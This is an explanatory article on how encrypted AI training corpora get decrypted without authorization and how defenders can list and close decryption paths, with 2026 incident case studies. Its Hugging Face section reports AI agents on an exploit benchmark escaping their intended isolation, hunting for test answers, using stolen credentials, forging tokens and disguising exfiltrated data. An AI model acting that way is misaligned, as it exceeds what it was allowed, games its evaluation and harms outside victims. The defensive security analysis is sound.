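# Unauthorized decryption of AI training datasets: how it happens and how to prevent it

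## How training datasets are encrypted and what it takes to read them

Encryption turns readable data, or plaintext, into ciphertext, which looks like random noise to anyone without the right key. AI developers use it to protect the training corpus, the data a model learns from. A corpus usually exists in raw, cleaned, and tokenized versions. In the tokenized version, software has replaced words and word fragments with numbers, but this adds no secrecy because anyone with the matching vocabulary can turn the numbers back into text. Engineers split each version into many files, called shards, so that many machines can read it at once.

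Unauthorized decryption means obtaining the plaintext of an encrypted dataset without its owner's permission. The keys, and the people, services and programs allowed to use them, are usually easier to compromise than the cipher.

### Why thieves want training data

A corpus may contain personal records such as medical notes, customer emails or chat logs, which are useful for fraud and extortion. It may contain books or news archives that the developer licensed on terms that a leak could breach. Increasingly, it also contains expensive examples that experts were hired to write or grade. 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, relayed a report on the finances of Mercor, a US company that hires lawyers, doctors, writers and researchers to evaluate AI models' answers. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% from companies that build foundation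 models. It pays the experts about two-thirds of its revenue, or roughly $400 million for those six months.

The same material can reveal how a developer trains its models. A competitor could work out which skills the developer is trying to improve, and by what method, from the mix of sources, the tasks set for experts and the rules for grading answers. A breach at Mercor in March 2026 exposed personal data and may have exposed the training methods of leading labs, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026).

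### One shard, from upload to training

Data needs protection at rest (on a disk or backup), in transit (on a network) and in use (while a processor works on it). Storage encryption protects data at rest, and TLS, the protocol that also secures web browsing, usually protects data in transit. Data in use is harder to protect because ordinary training software computes on plaintext. Trusted execution environments address this problem by processing data in hardware-isolated areas meant to hide it from the machine's operator.

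Cloud storage shows how the pieces fit together. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, documents the sequence for its storage service, Amazon S3, when a customer uses it with a key management service (KMS). A KMS holds keys and uses them on behalf of callers whom its rules allow. A shard goes through these steps:

1. An engineer's program uploads the shard over TLS. Amazon S3 receives it as plaintext.
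2. Amazon S3 requests a data key, the key that will encrypt this particular shard.
3. The KMS generates the data key and encrypts a copy of it under a wrapping key, which is a key for encrypting other keys. It returns both the plaintext data key and the encrypted copy.
4. Amazon S3 encrypts the shard with the plaintext data key and then removes that key from memory as soon as possible.
5. Amazon S3 stores the encrypted data key as metadata alongside the encrypted shard.
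6. Later, a training job requests the shard. The job acts under a role, an identity with set permissions that a person or program can take on temporarily.
7. Amazon S3 sends the encrypted data key to the KMS. If the permissions allow it, the KMS decrypts ("unwraps") the data key and returns it.
8. Amazon S3 decrypts the shard, removes the data key from memory again, and sends the plaintext to the job over TLS.

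Engineers call this method envelope encryption. Its main advantage is that the owner can store the encrypted data key next to the data, where it is easy to find but useless without its wrapping key, and concentrate on guarding a much smaller number of wrapping keys. Google Cloud uses the same design for its own storage. It breaks data into chunks, gives each chunk its own data key, and keeps most wrapping keys in a central store that checks and logs each use. However, anyone who can use a wrapping key can recover every data key under it, and can then decrypt every shard those keys protect if they can reach the ciphertext.

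The wrapping keys therefore get the strongest protection. A KMS typically keeps them in hardware security modules (HSMs), tamper-resistant devices that use keys without releasing them. AWS states that its HSMs decrypt a wrapping key only in volatile memory, for the few milliseconds an operation takes, and that nobody, including AWS operators, can view or export the plaintext key. Customers have to trust AWS on part of this, although its HSMs outside the China regions have been validated under FIPS 140-3, the US government standard for cryptographic modules.

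Even a perfect HSM leaves two weaknesses. First, it unwraps data keys for any caller the rules allow, even if the person behind the request is not the rightful user. Second, the data keys leave the KMS. AWS's *Generate data keys* explains that the KMS returns them in plaintext for use elsewhere and does not store, manage or track them afterwards. A program that keeps a copy of a data key can decrypt that shard again without contacting the KMS or adding an entry to the KMS log. AWS's *GenerateDataKey* describes an option that can avoid part of this exposure, in which the KMS encrypts the returned data key so that only a verified trusted execution environment can decrypt it.

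Envelope encryption can also tie a data key to a label, which AWS calls the encryption context. Decryption fails unless the requester supplies the exact label used during encryption. By default, Amazon S3 uses the identifier of the file or of its bucket (the named container that holds the files). The label prevents mix-ups between encrypted data keys and makes the log of key use easier to read. It is no substitute for a password, because the software stores it unencrypted.

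### Who holds the plaintext and the keys

The eight steps above describe server-side encryption, in which the storage service encrypts data on arrival and returns plaintext to permitted callers. In client-side encryption, the owner's software encrypts each shard before upload. According to AWS's *Protecting data by using client-side encryption*, Amazon S3 then plays no part in encrypting or decrypting the files and does not detect that they are encrypted.

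Types of server-side encryption differ in who controls the long-term key. A customer can let the provider manage the key, control a key in a key management service (KMS), or supply its own key with each request. AWS now disables the last option by default for new buckets, according to its *Protecting data with server-side encryption*.

| Arrangement | Who controls the lasting key | Where the shard gets encrypted and decrypted | Does the storage service handle plaintext? |
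|---|---|---|---|
| Server-side, provider's key | The provider | Storage service | Yes |
| Server-side, customer's key in a KMS | The customer, through the rules on the key | Storage service | Yes |
| Server-side, key sent with each request | The customer | Storage service | Yes |
| Client-side | The customer | The customer's own programs | No |

Client-side encryption keeps the storage service from reading a training dataset, but how much the customer must still trust the provider depends on where the wrapping key is kept. According to AWS's *Amazon S3 Encryption Client concepts*, the customer may keep that key in AWS KMS, in an HSM or in another key management tool. If the customer chooses AWS KMS, the provider both stores the ciphertext and runs the service that unwraps the data keys, so the customer still relies on the provider's HSMs and internal controls. Keeping the wrapping key outside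 the provider avoids this, but the customer must then keep the key safe and available.

The training job ends up with plaintext whether or not the dataset is encrypted client-side. With client-side encryption, the job also handles the data keys, which makes the training machines somewhat more valuable to an attacker.

### A stolen disk and a stolen role

A thief who steals an encrypted disk from a data center can't read its data, because the disk holds ciphertext and, at most, some encrypted data keys, while the wrapping key is stored elsewhere. Google Cloud lists this protection as one of the main benefits of encryption at rest, and adds that an attacker would need both the right chunks and all of their keys.

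Server-side encryption does not stop a thief who steals the credentials of a role that may read the corpus. The storage service decrypts the shards and delivers them, just as it would for the real training job. For a caller with valid credentials and permission there is, in AWS's words, "no difference in the way you access encrypted or unencrypted objects". The thief does not need to know which key protects a shard, because a download request need not name the key as long as the caller has permission to decrypt with it, according to AWS re:Post's *Do I need to specify the AWS KMS key*.

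A KMS makes the stolen role harder to exploit, because AWS requires a separate permission to use the key. A role that can read the bucket but not use the key gets an error instead of a shard. With the provider's default keys, there is no separate key permission for the customer to withhold. Amazon S3 has automatically encrypted every new upload since January 5, 2023, so practically any recent dataset there can be accurately described as "encrypted at rest", regardless of who can have it decrypted.

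### Three forms of decryption capability

It is useful to have one term for everything that lets a person or program obtain the plaintext. A decryption capability can take any of these forms:

- **A key.** A data key opens its own shard, and a wrapping key opens every shard beneath it. The holder also needs the ciphertext. With both in hand, the holder can decrypt on a private machine, out of the owner's sight, and changing permissions at the KMS will not undo the theft.
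- **Permission to have a service decrypt.** The holder never sees a wrapping key and may never see a data key. This form depends on the service's continued cooperation, so the owner can withdraw it and has a chance of finding its use in the logs. Withdrawal does nothing about shards that the holder has already downloaded.
- **Control of a program that reads the plaintext.** An attacker who takes over a training job, or the tool that cleans the raw data, gets whatever that program gets. The requests to the KMS come from the proper role on the proper machine, which makes them hard to tell from normal work.

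Anyone who obtains a plaintext copy of a dataset can read it without decrypting anything. Engineers routinely make such copies of encrypted datasets, for example when they cache shards on a local disk, save a sample to investigate a bug or export a cleaned version to another team. Wide internal access can have much the same effect, because employees who can already see the data don't need to decrypt it. TechSpot reported in *Meta hits pause on AI training project* (2026) that Meta paused an AI training project after employee data became visible across the company.

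### Why training makes protection hard

A training corpus is harder to protect than an archive that nobody reads, because the archive's owner can withhold decryption rights from almost everyone. The corpus has to be readable quickly and in bulk, since expensive hardware sits idle if the data arrives late. A large run may involve thousands of processes spread over many machines. Some fetch shards ahead of time, some shuffle and batch the examples, and others feed them to the processors that train the model. Plaintext can leak from any process that handles it, and the role these processes run under often needs access to much of the corpus for the length of the run.

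Reading a large dataset can also require many key checks. Unless a shortcut is in place, Amazon S3 calls the KMS for every request involving a file protected by a KMS key. A job that read two million such files three times would cause six million calls, assuming one request per file each time. AWS's *Reducing the cost of SSE-KMS with Amazon S3 Bucket Keys* explains how workloads with millions or billions of files can avoid many of these calls. S3 temporarily keeps a key for the whole bucket and uses it instead of calling the KMS repeatedly, which can cut the cost of KMS requests by up to 99%.

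This saving leaves the owner with less control. Amazon S3 fetches the bucket-level key at least once for each requester, so the KMS log records that requester's access. Later requests that use the same bucket-level key do not reach the KMS, and no one checks them against the rules on the wrapping key. The log has fewer entries, and they identify the bucket instead of the individual file. The option can still be reasonable, and it may be hard to avoid for a corpus of many small files, but an owner who turns it on can't rely on the KMS to check and record every read.

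### What the May 2025 joint guidance covers

Official advice on training data covers only part of this problem. In *AI Data Security* (2025), the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and the cybersecurity authorities of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom recommend encrypting data at rest, in transit and during processing. They describe AES-256, a cipher with a 256-bit key, as the de facto industry standard. For data in transit, they suggest TLS with AES-256, or post-quantum encryption, which is designed to resist attacks by quantum computers.

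The agencies call for storing data on certified devices that comply with FIPS 140-3. They consider Security Level 3 robust but let each organization choose a level that suits its risks. AWS reports Level 3 for the hardware security modules behind its Key Management Service outside China. The agencies also advise organizations to classify data by sensitivity, match access controls to the classification, and generally give an AI system's output the same classification as its input. They recommend processing data in secure enclaves and securely erasing drives before reusing or retiring them.

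The detailed risk sections cover other dangers: the data supply chain, maliciously modified ("poisoned") data, and drift, a gradual change in the data that a deployed system receives. The agencies report that some web-scale datasets can be effectively poisoned for as little as $60. They tell organizations to guard newly acquired data against insiders and network intruders, but the stated purpose is to prevent unauthorized modification. They do not discuss key theft, and none of their ten general practices covers who should hold the keys. A developer could follow all the advice on ciphers and certified storage and still lose a corpus to someone with a stolen role.

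Developers have to look to guidance on managing keys that is not specific to AI. *Recommendation for Key Management* (Barker and Barker, 2025), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, has sections on keeping an inventory of keys, revoking them and recovering after a compromise.

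## Listing everyone and everything that can decrypt

A defender first needs a list of every person, program and service that can obtain the plaintext of the training corpus. The key policy, the rules for who may use a key, supplies only part of that list. Someone not named in the policy may still be able to start a job that reads the corpus, change the software the job runs, or restore an old copy under looser rules.

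The work has five steps:

1. Find every copy of the corpus, from the vendors that supply data to the backups.
2. For each copy, record where plaintext exists, which key protects the stored files and which identities can use that key.
3. Trace who can act through those identities or give themselves the same rights.
4. Rank the datasets by sensitivity, and remove the least necessary paths to the most sensitive ones.
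5. Compare the list with evidence from elsewhere, such as disk scans and contracts, to find what it missed.

Most of this is ordinary data security. The Atlantic Council's *Securing AI Data Supply Chain* (2025), a report from a US think tank, concludes that existing standards for access control, monitoring and encryption could address many of the risks to AI data. But an inventory that covers only live systems could miss most of the training corpus. In most software projects, the sensitive data sits in the live system and developers test with fake data. AI engineers need the real data to train a model, so the development environment holds it, according to *Development-time threats*, guidance from the software security nonprofit OWASP.

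### Copies of the corpus at each stage

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry nonprofit, gives developers detailed instructions for this kind of inventory in its *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026). It asks them to document how data flows from ingestion to training and to record where each dataset and its backups are and who may access the dataset. It also asks them to include data moving between services and data in caches.

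The table shows typical entries. A real inventory has a row for each copy, with the actual names of keys and accounts.

| Stage | Where plaintext exists | Key on the stored copy | Identities to record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data vendors | Vendor's machines and its workers' screens | Vendor's own key | Vendor's staff and subcontractors |
| Raw storage | Storage service, while it answers a request | Wrapping key for raw data | Upload job, staff who inspect new data |
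| Cleaning jobs | Memory and temporary files | Often only the machine's disk key | Cleaning role, maintainers of its software |
| Tokenized shards | Storage service and training processes | Wrapping key for the shards | Training role |
| Caches on training machines | Local disk | Machine's disk key, if any | Everyone who can log in, other jobs on the machine |
| Notebooks | Memory and saved output | Key for the notebook storage | Notebook's role, its user, anyone with a shared copy |
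| Evaluation copies | Evaluation jobs and reviewers' files | Key for the evaluation storage | Evaluation staff, outside testers |
| Backups | Restored copies | Backup key, sometimes an old one | Backup service, staff who can start a restore |

The owner can't inspect a vendor's machines, so the first row has to start from paperwork. The alliance asks developers to keep a register of the outside firms that process personal or sensitive data for them. The register lists each engagement's purpose, data categories, approval and dates, which is most of the information the inventory needs.

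For the cleaning stage, the inventory should name the outside packages each job loads as well as the accounts. The packages are easy to forget, but a library can usually read whatever the job that loads it can read. OWASP warns that malicious components in the data-processing tools or the training framework could gain access to the training data.

On a running machine, any program with permission to read a cached file gets plaintext, even though the disk may well be encrypted, because the operating system has already unlocked it. These reads don't go through the KMS, so its log doesn't show them.

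Notebooks are documents in which researchers run code and see the results beside it. SageMaker Studio, AWS's notebook environment, runs with the permissions of a role attached to the user's profile, according to *Permissions management*. A researcher who prints a few hundred training examples to look for errors may save them in the notebook along with the code. Anyone who opens that file can then read the examples, even if they have no right to access the corpus.

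For evaluation copies, the Cloud Security Alliance says to get the data owner's authorization before copying production data into a non-production environment, and to copy only what is necessary. Since the real data here starts out in development, not production, it makes more sense to apply the rule to any copy that leaves the environment the owner approved it for.

*Baseline Security Controls*, part of an AI security guide from the US research organization RAND, recommends immutable backups, which nobody can alter, partly to defend against data poisoning. But if nobody can delete such a backup early, anyone who can restore it has a path to the plaintext until the retention period ends, so the inventory should give that date.

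### Who can use each key

The next task is to find out who can use each key in the table. On AWS, this starts with listing the keys. AWS re:Post's *Streamlining KMS administrative access audits* advises collecting every key and its policy from every region where the organization operates. A list that covers only the main region can miss the key to an old backup in another region.

AWS says a complete list of who and what can decrypt with a key requires checking the key policy, all grants and potentially every IAM policy. A grant is a separate permission attached to a key. IAM policies are the permissions that administrators attach to users and roles in AWS's identity system. AWS's default key policy lets an account's administrators give access to the key through IAM, so users and roles may have access even if the key policy does not list them, according to AWS's *Examining the key policy*.

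Sometimes a key policy grants decryption permission to an entire outside account, such as a partner's. That account's administrators can then pass the permission on to their own users, and the key's owner can't see which ones. Until the partner supplies names, the accurate list entry is "unknown number of identities".

AWS also offers a policy simulator, which shows whether an identity's permissions allow a given action. AWS's *Examining IAM policies* tells administrators to repeat the test for every user, group and role in the account. This will catch a forgotten permission to decrypt, but not a researcher who lacks that permission and can start a job that has it.

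### Tracing indirect rights

Indirect rights let someone reach the plaintext through another identity, or change the rules so that they can decrypt it directly. The Cloud Security Alliance asks for a map of "indirect access paths, and nested group memberships" but gives no method for drawing one. A simple method is to list the identities that can use the key, add everyone who can act through them, and repeat this for each new name until a full pass adds nobody.

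At each pass, the defender should check who can do any of the following:

- **Take on a permitted role.** One role may be able to take on a second, which can take on a third, so the defender has to follow the whole chain.
- **Submit a job under the role.** On AWS, a data scientist who launches a training job passes a role to the training service, which runs the job with that role's permissions. The security company Elastic describes this as a known way to gain extra privileges in *AWS SageMaker Execution Role Passed by Unusual Principal*. The person needs permission to pass the role, but no permission to decrypt.
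- **Change the code that the role runs.** This includes the maintainers of the training software and the build service, the program that turns their source code into the version that jobs load.
- **Edit the key policy.** The rights that administrators typically hold, as AWS re:Post lists them, do not include decryption. They do include rights to change a key's settings, and an administrator who can replace the key policy can add their own account to it. AWS guidance therefore says to limit that right to authorized people and to monitor its use.
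- **Restore a backup.** A restored copy may end up in a place with a different key and broader permissions.

The trace should also include AI agents. The alliance says the identity inventory should cover "AI identities" alongside people, service accounts and API keys. An agent that can submit training jobs through its own account is another identity with a path to plaintext.

### An illustrative example

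Suppose a company keeps its tokenized corpus under one wrapping key, and the key policy names two roles, one for training and one for cleaning. An auditor who reads only the policy will report that two identities can decrypt. Tracing the indirect rights gives a different answer:

| Path to plaintext | Identities |
|---|---|
| Named in the key policy | 2 roles |
| Can submit jobs under the training role | 40 researchers |
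| Can change the software that the training role runs | 5 maintainers and 1 build service |
| Can edit the key policy | 4 administrators |
| Can restore the data from backup | 1 backup service |
| **Total** | **53** |

Of these 53 identities, 49 are people. An attacker who took over any one of their accounts might be able to reach the corpus.

The example assumes that nobody appears in two groups, that the administrators can reach the encrypted files as well as the key, and that nobody outside the listed groups controls the build service or the backup service. A real audit would have to check these assumptions. If three other engineers could reconfigure the build service, the total would rise to 56.

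If one of the maintainers was also a researcher, the total would fall to 52, but that person would have two ways to decrypt the data. They could still change the software after losing the right to submit jobs.

The total also doesn't measure how easy each path is to use. If a second maintainer had to approve every software change and a second administrator had to approve every edit to the key policy, no maintainer or administrator could reach the plaintext alone, but 44 other identities still could. Two maintainers or two administrators acting together could also still reach it, so their paths should stay on the list with a note of the approval they require.

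### Deciding which paths to remove first

The importance of each path depends on the data it exposes, so the defender has to rank the datasets first. The Cloud Security Alliance suggests classes such as public, confidential and personal data, and says the label should follow the data through its lifecycle. Tokenized shards made from medical notes, and cached copies of those shards, are as sensitive as the notes. A collection of public web pages ranks much lower, although the developer may still want to hide which pages it chose.

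A mixed dataset should take the classification of its most sensitive part. If medical notes make up 2% of a corpus, this rule also puts the other 98% under the strictest controls, which will slow down many people who never need the notes. Storing the notes separately is often better. OWASP recommends dividing development data into restricted areas, such as one for data engineering and another for training, and admitting only people who need to work with the data directly.

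RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* ranks controls for AI security in general by how much risk they could remove, scoring each by a weighted sum of the threats it addresses. RAND calls the ranking a starting point, and it does not transfer well to decryption. Least privilege, which means limiting access to what a job requires, should come first when listing who and what can decrypt a corpus, but RAND places it fourth among the five controls for staff in the design phase. Training employees to recognize manipulation ranks higher, partly because RAND links it to attacks on a model's inputs.

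It makes sense to start by closing the decryption paths nobody uses, because doing so has almost no downside. The alliance recommends revoking unused permissions and checking access rights against the dates of active projects, so that people do not keep access after a project ends.

The few identities that could expose a whole sensitive dataset on their own come next. In the example, these include the four administrators and the build service. Requiring a second person to approve policy edits affects only the four administrators, who should rarely need to make them.

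The 40 researchers are the largest group and the hardest to reduce, because they use their access every day. But many may not need the full corpus. If 30 of them could work with a small sample with personal details removed, giving their jobs a narrower role would cut the original total from 53 to 23. The company would have to weigh that against the time researchers lose when the sample is too small.

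### What RAND and the Cloud Security Alliance require

Developers can check this work against lists of controls in two 2026 publications. RAND's *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues, 2026) offers practical steps for reducing a system's most relevant risks and is not meant to replace compliance frameworks. The Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix is closer to such a framework. Version 1.1 has 247 control objectives in 18 domains and comes with materials for assessments and audits, according to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* (2026).

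| Subject | RAND baseline controls for the design phase | AI Controls Matrix 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Access to sensitive data | Only as needed, according to role and clearance | According to role, for a limited time, with the data owner's approval |
| Training jobs | Only authorized users may start or change training | Detailed permissions for training operations; only staff involved in training may enter the environment |
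| Keys | Secret managers for API keys; cryptographic keys for secure enclaves | An inventory that tracks each key's status; separate keys for separate purposes |
| List of identities | None | People, service accounts, API keys and AI identities, including indirect access |
| Checks | Continuous monitoring for unauthorized access | Access reviews at least once a year |

A developer who follows either publication should question why 40 researchers can submit jobs under the training role. The matrix is much more useful for building the list, because it calls for inventories of data, keys and identities. It also calls for role-based limits on decryption while staff prepare data or analyze models, which is close to the list's purpose of showing who and what can decrypt.

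The matrix is weaker at explaining how to carry out its controls. Its cryptography domain has 21 controls, including those for generating, recovering and destroying keys, but the general instructions for all of them are the same six steps about writing, approving and reviewing policies. The advice specific to model developers is better, but a company could follow it and still have separate lists of keys and identities, which it would have to join to learn who can decrypt what.

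### How lists go wrong

Even a careful inventory will be incomplete, because the people who compile it can list only what they know about. Each common type of omission takes a different kind of evidence to find.

Forgotten plaintext caches often come from jobs that crashed before deleting their temporary files. The KMS log won't reveal them, so someone has to search the disks. One way is to compare cryptographic hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from a file's contents. The NSA and its partner agencies recommend hashes for detecting changes to datasets, and a hash of a shard's plaintext can also locate exact copies of it. It won't match a copy that differs by even one character, such as a sample or a reformatted version. To find those, the defender can look for unusually large files on training machines and ask the teams responsible what the files contain.

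Service accounts are used by programs, so old ones often aren't closed the way a departing employee's account is, and the engineer who set one up may have left years ago. The alliance recommends giving every such account a named owner and using automated tools to find unused or ownerless ones. Comparing the owners with the current staff list will reveal many of these accounts, and checking when each was last used will reveal others. An account that hasn't been used recently may still be needed, for example by a backup service that restores data only after a disaster, so it is safer to disable a doubtful account for a while before deleting it.

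The owner's scans cannot find copies held by vendors, so the owner has to trace them through contracts, transfer logs and invoices, which show what it sent or received and when the work ended. The Cloud Security Alliance advises obtaining a certificate of destruction from managed service providers. If there is no certificate for a delivery, the vendor probably still has a copy, which a breach at the vendor could expose. A certificate is only the vendor's own statement that it destroyed the data, and it may not cover a subcontractor that received the same files.

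The list also goes out of date. The alliance sets a minimum of one review a year for data inventories and access rights, and gives quarterly access reviews as an example. An administrator can create a new way to decrypt the data in minutes, so a sensitive corpus needs alerts between reviews. The alliance recommends notifying the security team whenever someone creates an identity or changes its permissions, and AWS guidance calls for detecting every change to a key policy. After each alert, someone should retrace the indirect rights for the key or role that changed.

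## How outsiders gain the ability to decrypt

An outsider starts with no place on the list of identities that can decrypt a training corpus. The usual way in is to take over an identity that already has one. Incidents from 2026 illustrate four paths:

| Path | Where it occurred | Permission at risk | Control that might have interrupted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code running in a data-processing worker | Hugging Face, July | The worker's access to private data and internal credentials | Opening untrusted files on isolated machines with no valuable credentials |
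| Software that collects credentials | LiteLLM, March and October | A library's ability to read what its host program can read | Waiting at least a day before installing new releases |
| A compromised supplier | Mercor, March; Fireworks AI, October | The supplier's access to customers' data | Giving the supplier less data, for less time |
| Credentials left in public data | Public datasets on Hugging Face | Whatever the credential's owner may do | Revoking every exposed credential |

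The companies involved did not report that anyone had broken a cipher. They also said little about whether they had encrypted the stolen data, so in most of these cases we can only infer how attackers obtained plaintext.

### Code running in a data-processing worker

Data pipelines regularly open files that outsiders wrote. If a flaw in the software lets a file run code when a machine opens it, the file's author gains that machine's permissions.

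In July 2026, an intruder broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. A malicious dataset ran code on one of the company's workers, the programs that automatically process uploaded datasets. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder then took control of the underlying machine and collected credentials for cloud accounts and clusters, which are groups of machines managed together. Over a weekend, the intruder spread to several internal clusters and gained access to a limited set of internal datasets. The company found no sign that the intruder had tampered with public models or datasets.

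Hugging Face could tell that an AI agent system had carried out the attack, but it didn't know whose. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that the agents were its own, and it published a technical report in August. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws, with some safeguards turned off. OpenAI had meant to keep them off the internet, but they gained access, inferred that Hugging Face might host solutions to the test, and went looking for them. The two companies connected their investigations partly by comparing credentials. OpenAI had found credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face had already replaced two of them.

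The agents began with credentials that other people had exposed. On July 10, one agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and shared them with other agents. The accounts could upload to the platform. The next day, an agent published a dataset that caused a worker to expose some of its own credentials. Agents eventually ran code on 41 workers, and they went from a single worker to administrative access across several clusters in less than 13 hours.

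The workers needed to read datasets to do their job, but at least one could also read a secret that gave far more access than the job required. An agent used that worker's identity to read the secret, a credential for the tool that manages access to Hugging Face's clusters, and gained an administrator's read-only view of a whole cluster. Another agent obtained the temporary credentials of a worker's machine. Those credentials had narrower permissions, so the agent could look up the machine and its workload, but the system refused its requests for cluster secrets.

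Neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI said in its account of the intrusion whether the datasets were encrypted. Encryption at rest would probably have made no difference. One agent used a stolen production credential to read ten protected rows of an evaluation dataset. A service that shows users a dataset's rows has to decrypt them first, so it would presumably have decrypted them for the agent too.

Another agent used Hugging Face's signing material to forge an access token, then used the token to download a 731 MB private file. A service uses a signing key to mark its tokens as genuine. The key doesn't encrypt anything, but anyone who has it may be able to create a token that the service accepts, and so get the service to decrypt files. An inventory of decryption capabilities should therefore include signing keys as well as encryption keys.

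The agents also used encryption. One downloaded a 16 MB private archive, encrypted it, split it into five parts and uploaded the parts to a public dataset. A defender searching for the archive by its hash would not have found it there.

Hugging Face closed the flaws in its dataset processing, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the stolen credentials. It also tightened the rules on what may run on its clusters, and changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes, any day of the week. Closing the flaws blocks this route, but software that reads complex file formats tends to have other flaws.

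A more lasting control is to open untrusted files on an isolated machine that cannot reach the internet and can decrypt only the file it is working on. For a training corpus, the developer could split the cleaning role in two. The first role would convert newly acquired data to a simple format, such as plain text, and could decrypt only that data. The second would clean the converted files. An attacker who took over the conversion job would see the new data but not the rest of the corpus. The split adds a processing step and another temporary copy, which the developer would have to protect and delete.

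### Software that collects credentials

Attackers can get malicious code into a company by publishing it in a library that the company installs itself. LiteLLM is an open-source Python library that connects applications to different companies' AI services. A data team might use it in a cleaning job that uses a language model to label training examples. Twice in 2026, attackers published versions of LiteLLM that collected credentials from the machines that installed them.

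In late March, a hacking group called TeamPCP published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the public index from which developers install Python packages. The Next Web reported that the group had obtained a LiteLLM maintainer's credentials through an earlier attack on Trivy, a security scanner. The malicious versions, which stayed up for roughly 40 minutes, searched for cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets, and one of them ran whenever Python started. In August, *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported that the releases may have exposed credentials from more than 2,500 organizations.

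*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces the October attack to a mistake in May. On May 27, a configuration file in one of LiteLLM's public code repositories exposed the master key to an internal tool for running AI agents. Staff soon noticed, removed the file from view and identified which exposed keys needed to be revoked, but they never revoked the master key. An attacker used it on October 10, 136 days after the exposure.

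The internal tool stored a token for GitHub, the service where LiteLLM keeps its source code. The token belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organization and had the owner's full rights, although the tool only needed to propose code changes. The attacker used it to collect more tokens, including those of two engineers who helped maintain the software.

LiteLLM normally required one engineer to start a release and a special account, locked to a physical device in its office, to approve it. That week it had let any two engineers start and approve a release between them so that it could publish fixes more often. The attacker used one stolen token to start the malicious release and another to approve it. Requiring two people offers little protection if one attacker can hold both people's credentials. Keeping the physical device requirement might not have been enough either, because Wang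 acknowledged that the owner's token could have removed it.

The malicious version, 1.107.0, went out on October 21:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| About 11:40 | The attacker publishes the malicious version |
| Shortly before 13:00 | LiteLLM learns of it |
| By 13:23 | The release is frozen on PyPI |
| By 14:20 | LiteLLM removes the copies packaged for Docker, a system for running software in containers |
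| By about 16:10 | The attacker is trying stolen AWS credentials |

Martin (2026) reported in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* that the attacker was testing credentials within about four and a half hours of the upload. The security company Wiz put the number of downloads at about 49,000. Automated systems often download the same package many times, so this is not a count of victims. When Martin wrote, no organization had publicly confirmed a breach linked to the release.

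The October attacker checked which AI models the stolen AWS accounts could use. This fits LLMjacking, a crime in which thieves run AI services at the victim's expense. There is no public evidence that the attacker was looking for training data. However, if any of the stolen credentials belonged to a role that could read a corpus and use its key, the attacker could also have had the corpus decrypted.

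Removing the release did not protect companies that had already installed it. It may already have been off PyPI for nearly three hours when the reported credential tests took place. The malware ran whenever Python started on an infected machine, even if the program did not use LiteLLM. LiteLLM told anyone who had installed the version on an internet-connected computer to assume their credentials were stolen and to change every password and key the computer could reach.

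A company that installed only releases at least a day old would have avoided both attacks, because the malicious versions disappeared from PyPI within hours. This rule would also delay urgent security fixes, so someone needs the authority to make exceptions. Blocking connections from training machines to unapproved servers would also help, since malware has to send the credentials somewhere. Short-lived credentials would give the thief less time to use them.

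The master key needed a simpler remedy. Deleting a file doesn't disable the key inside it, and anyone who copied the file first still has the key. LiteLLM's staff had already worked out that they should revoke the master key, but they had no check that someone had done so.

### A compromised supplier: Mercor

The data supplier Mercor was among the victims of the March attack on LiteLLM. A breach at such a supplier can expose several developers' data at once, regardless of the controls on their own systems.

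Much of what circulated about the breach did not come from Mercor:

| Statement | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| The LiteLLM attack affected Mercor | Mercor |
| The thieves took as much as 4 TB, including source code and database records | Lapsus$, an extortion group |
| The data includes 939 GB of source code, a 211 GB user database and about 3 TB of interview videos and identity documents | Court filings and the hackers' claims |
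| The breach may have exposed customers' datasets and details of their secret AI projects | Unconfirmed reports |

Mercor told Fortune that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected, that it had moved quickly to contain the incident, and that outside specialists were investigating. It did not answer specific questions about Lapsus$'s claims, according to *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026). Lapsus$ published samples that appeared to include Slack data, internal ticketing information and two videos of contractors talking with Mercor's AI systems. The samples suggest the group had at least some real data, but they can't confirm the total amount.

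It isn't clear how Lapsus$ obtained the data. One plausible inference is that the malicious library collected credentials for Mercor's storage and TeamPCP passed them on to Lapsus$. Security researchers believed the two groups had started working together. Neither Nolan nor The Next Web reported whether Mercor had encrypted the files, but server-side encryption would not have stopped a thief with the right credentials.

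Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely, while OpenAI investigated but kept its projects going. A pause can't recover data a supplier already holds, so it is best to limit that data before sending it. For example, a developer could give each supplier only the tasks and grading rules its experts need and require it to delete finished work on a fixed schedule.

### A compromised supplier: Fireworks AI

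Fireworks AI runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers, some of whom store datasets with it. Before the breach, it told customers that it encrypted all stored datasets. It offered neither client-side encryption nor customer-managed keys, according to Fireworks AI's *Data security*. Customers therefore had to rely on keys that Fireworks or its cloud providers controlled.

On October 6, 2026, Fireworks discovered that someone was using its internal credentials without permission. On October 23, hackers attacked a cloud provider that hosted its research machines. The next day, they used the provider to reach Fireworks' development machines and run a program there, which affected more customer data (Greig, 2026, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*). According to *Fireworks AI Breach Exposed Uber Driver Licenses* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), the breach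 also affected secrets, datasets and incomplete models for a limited set of accounts.

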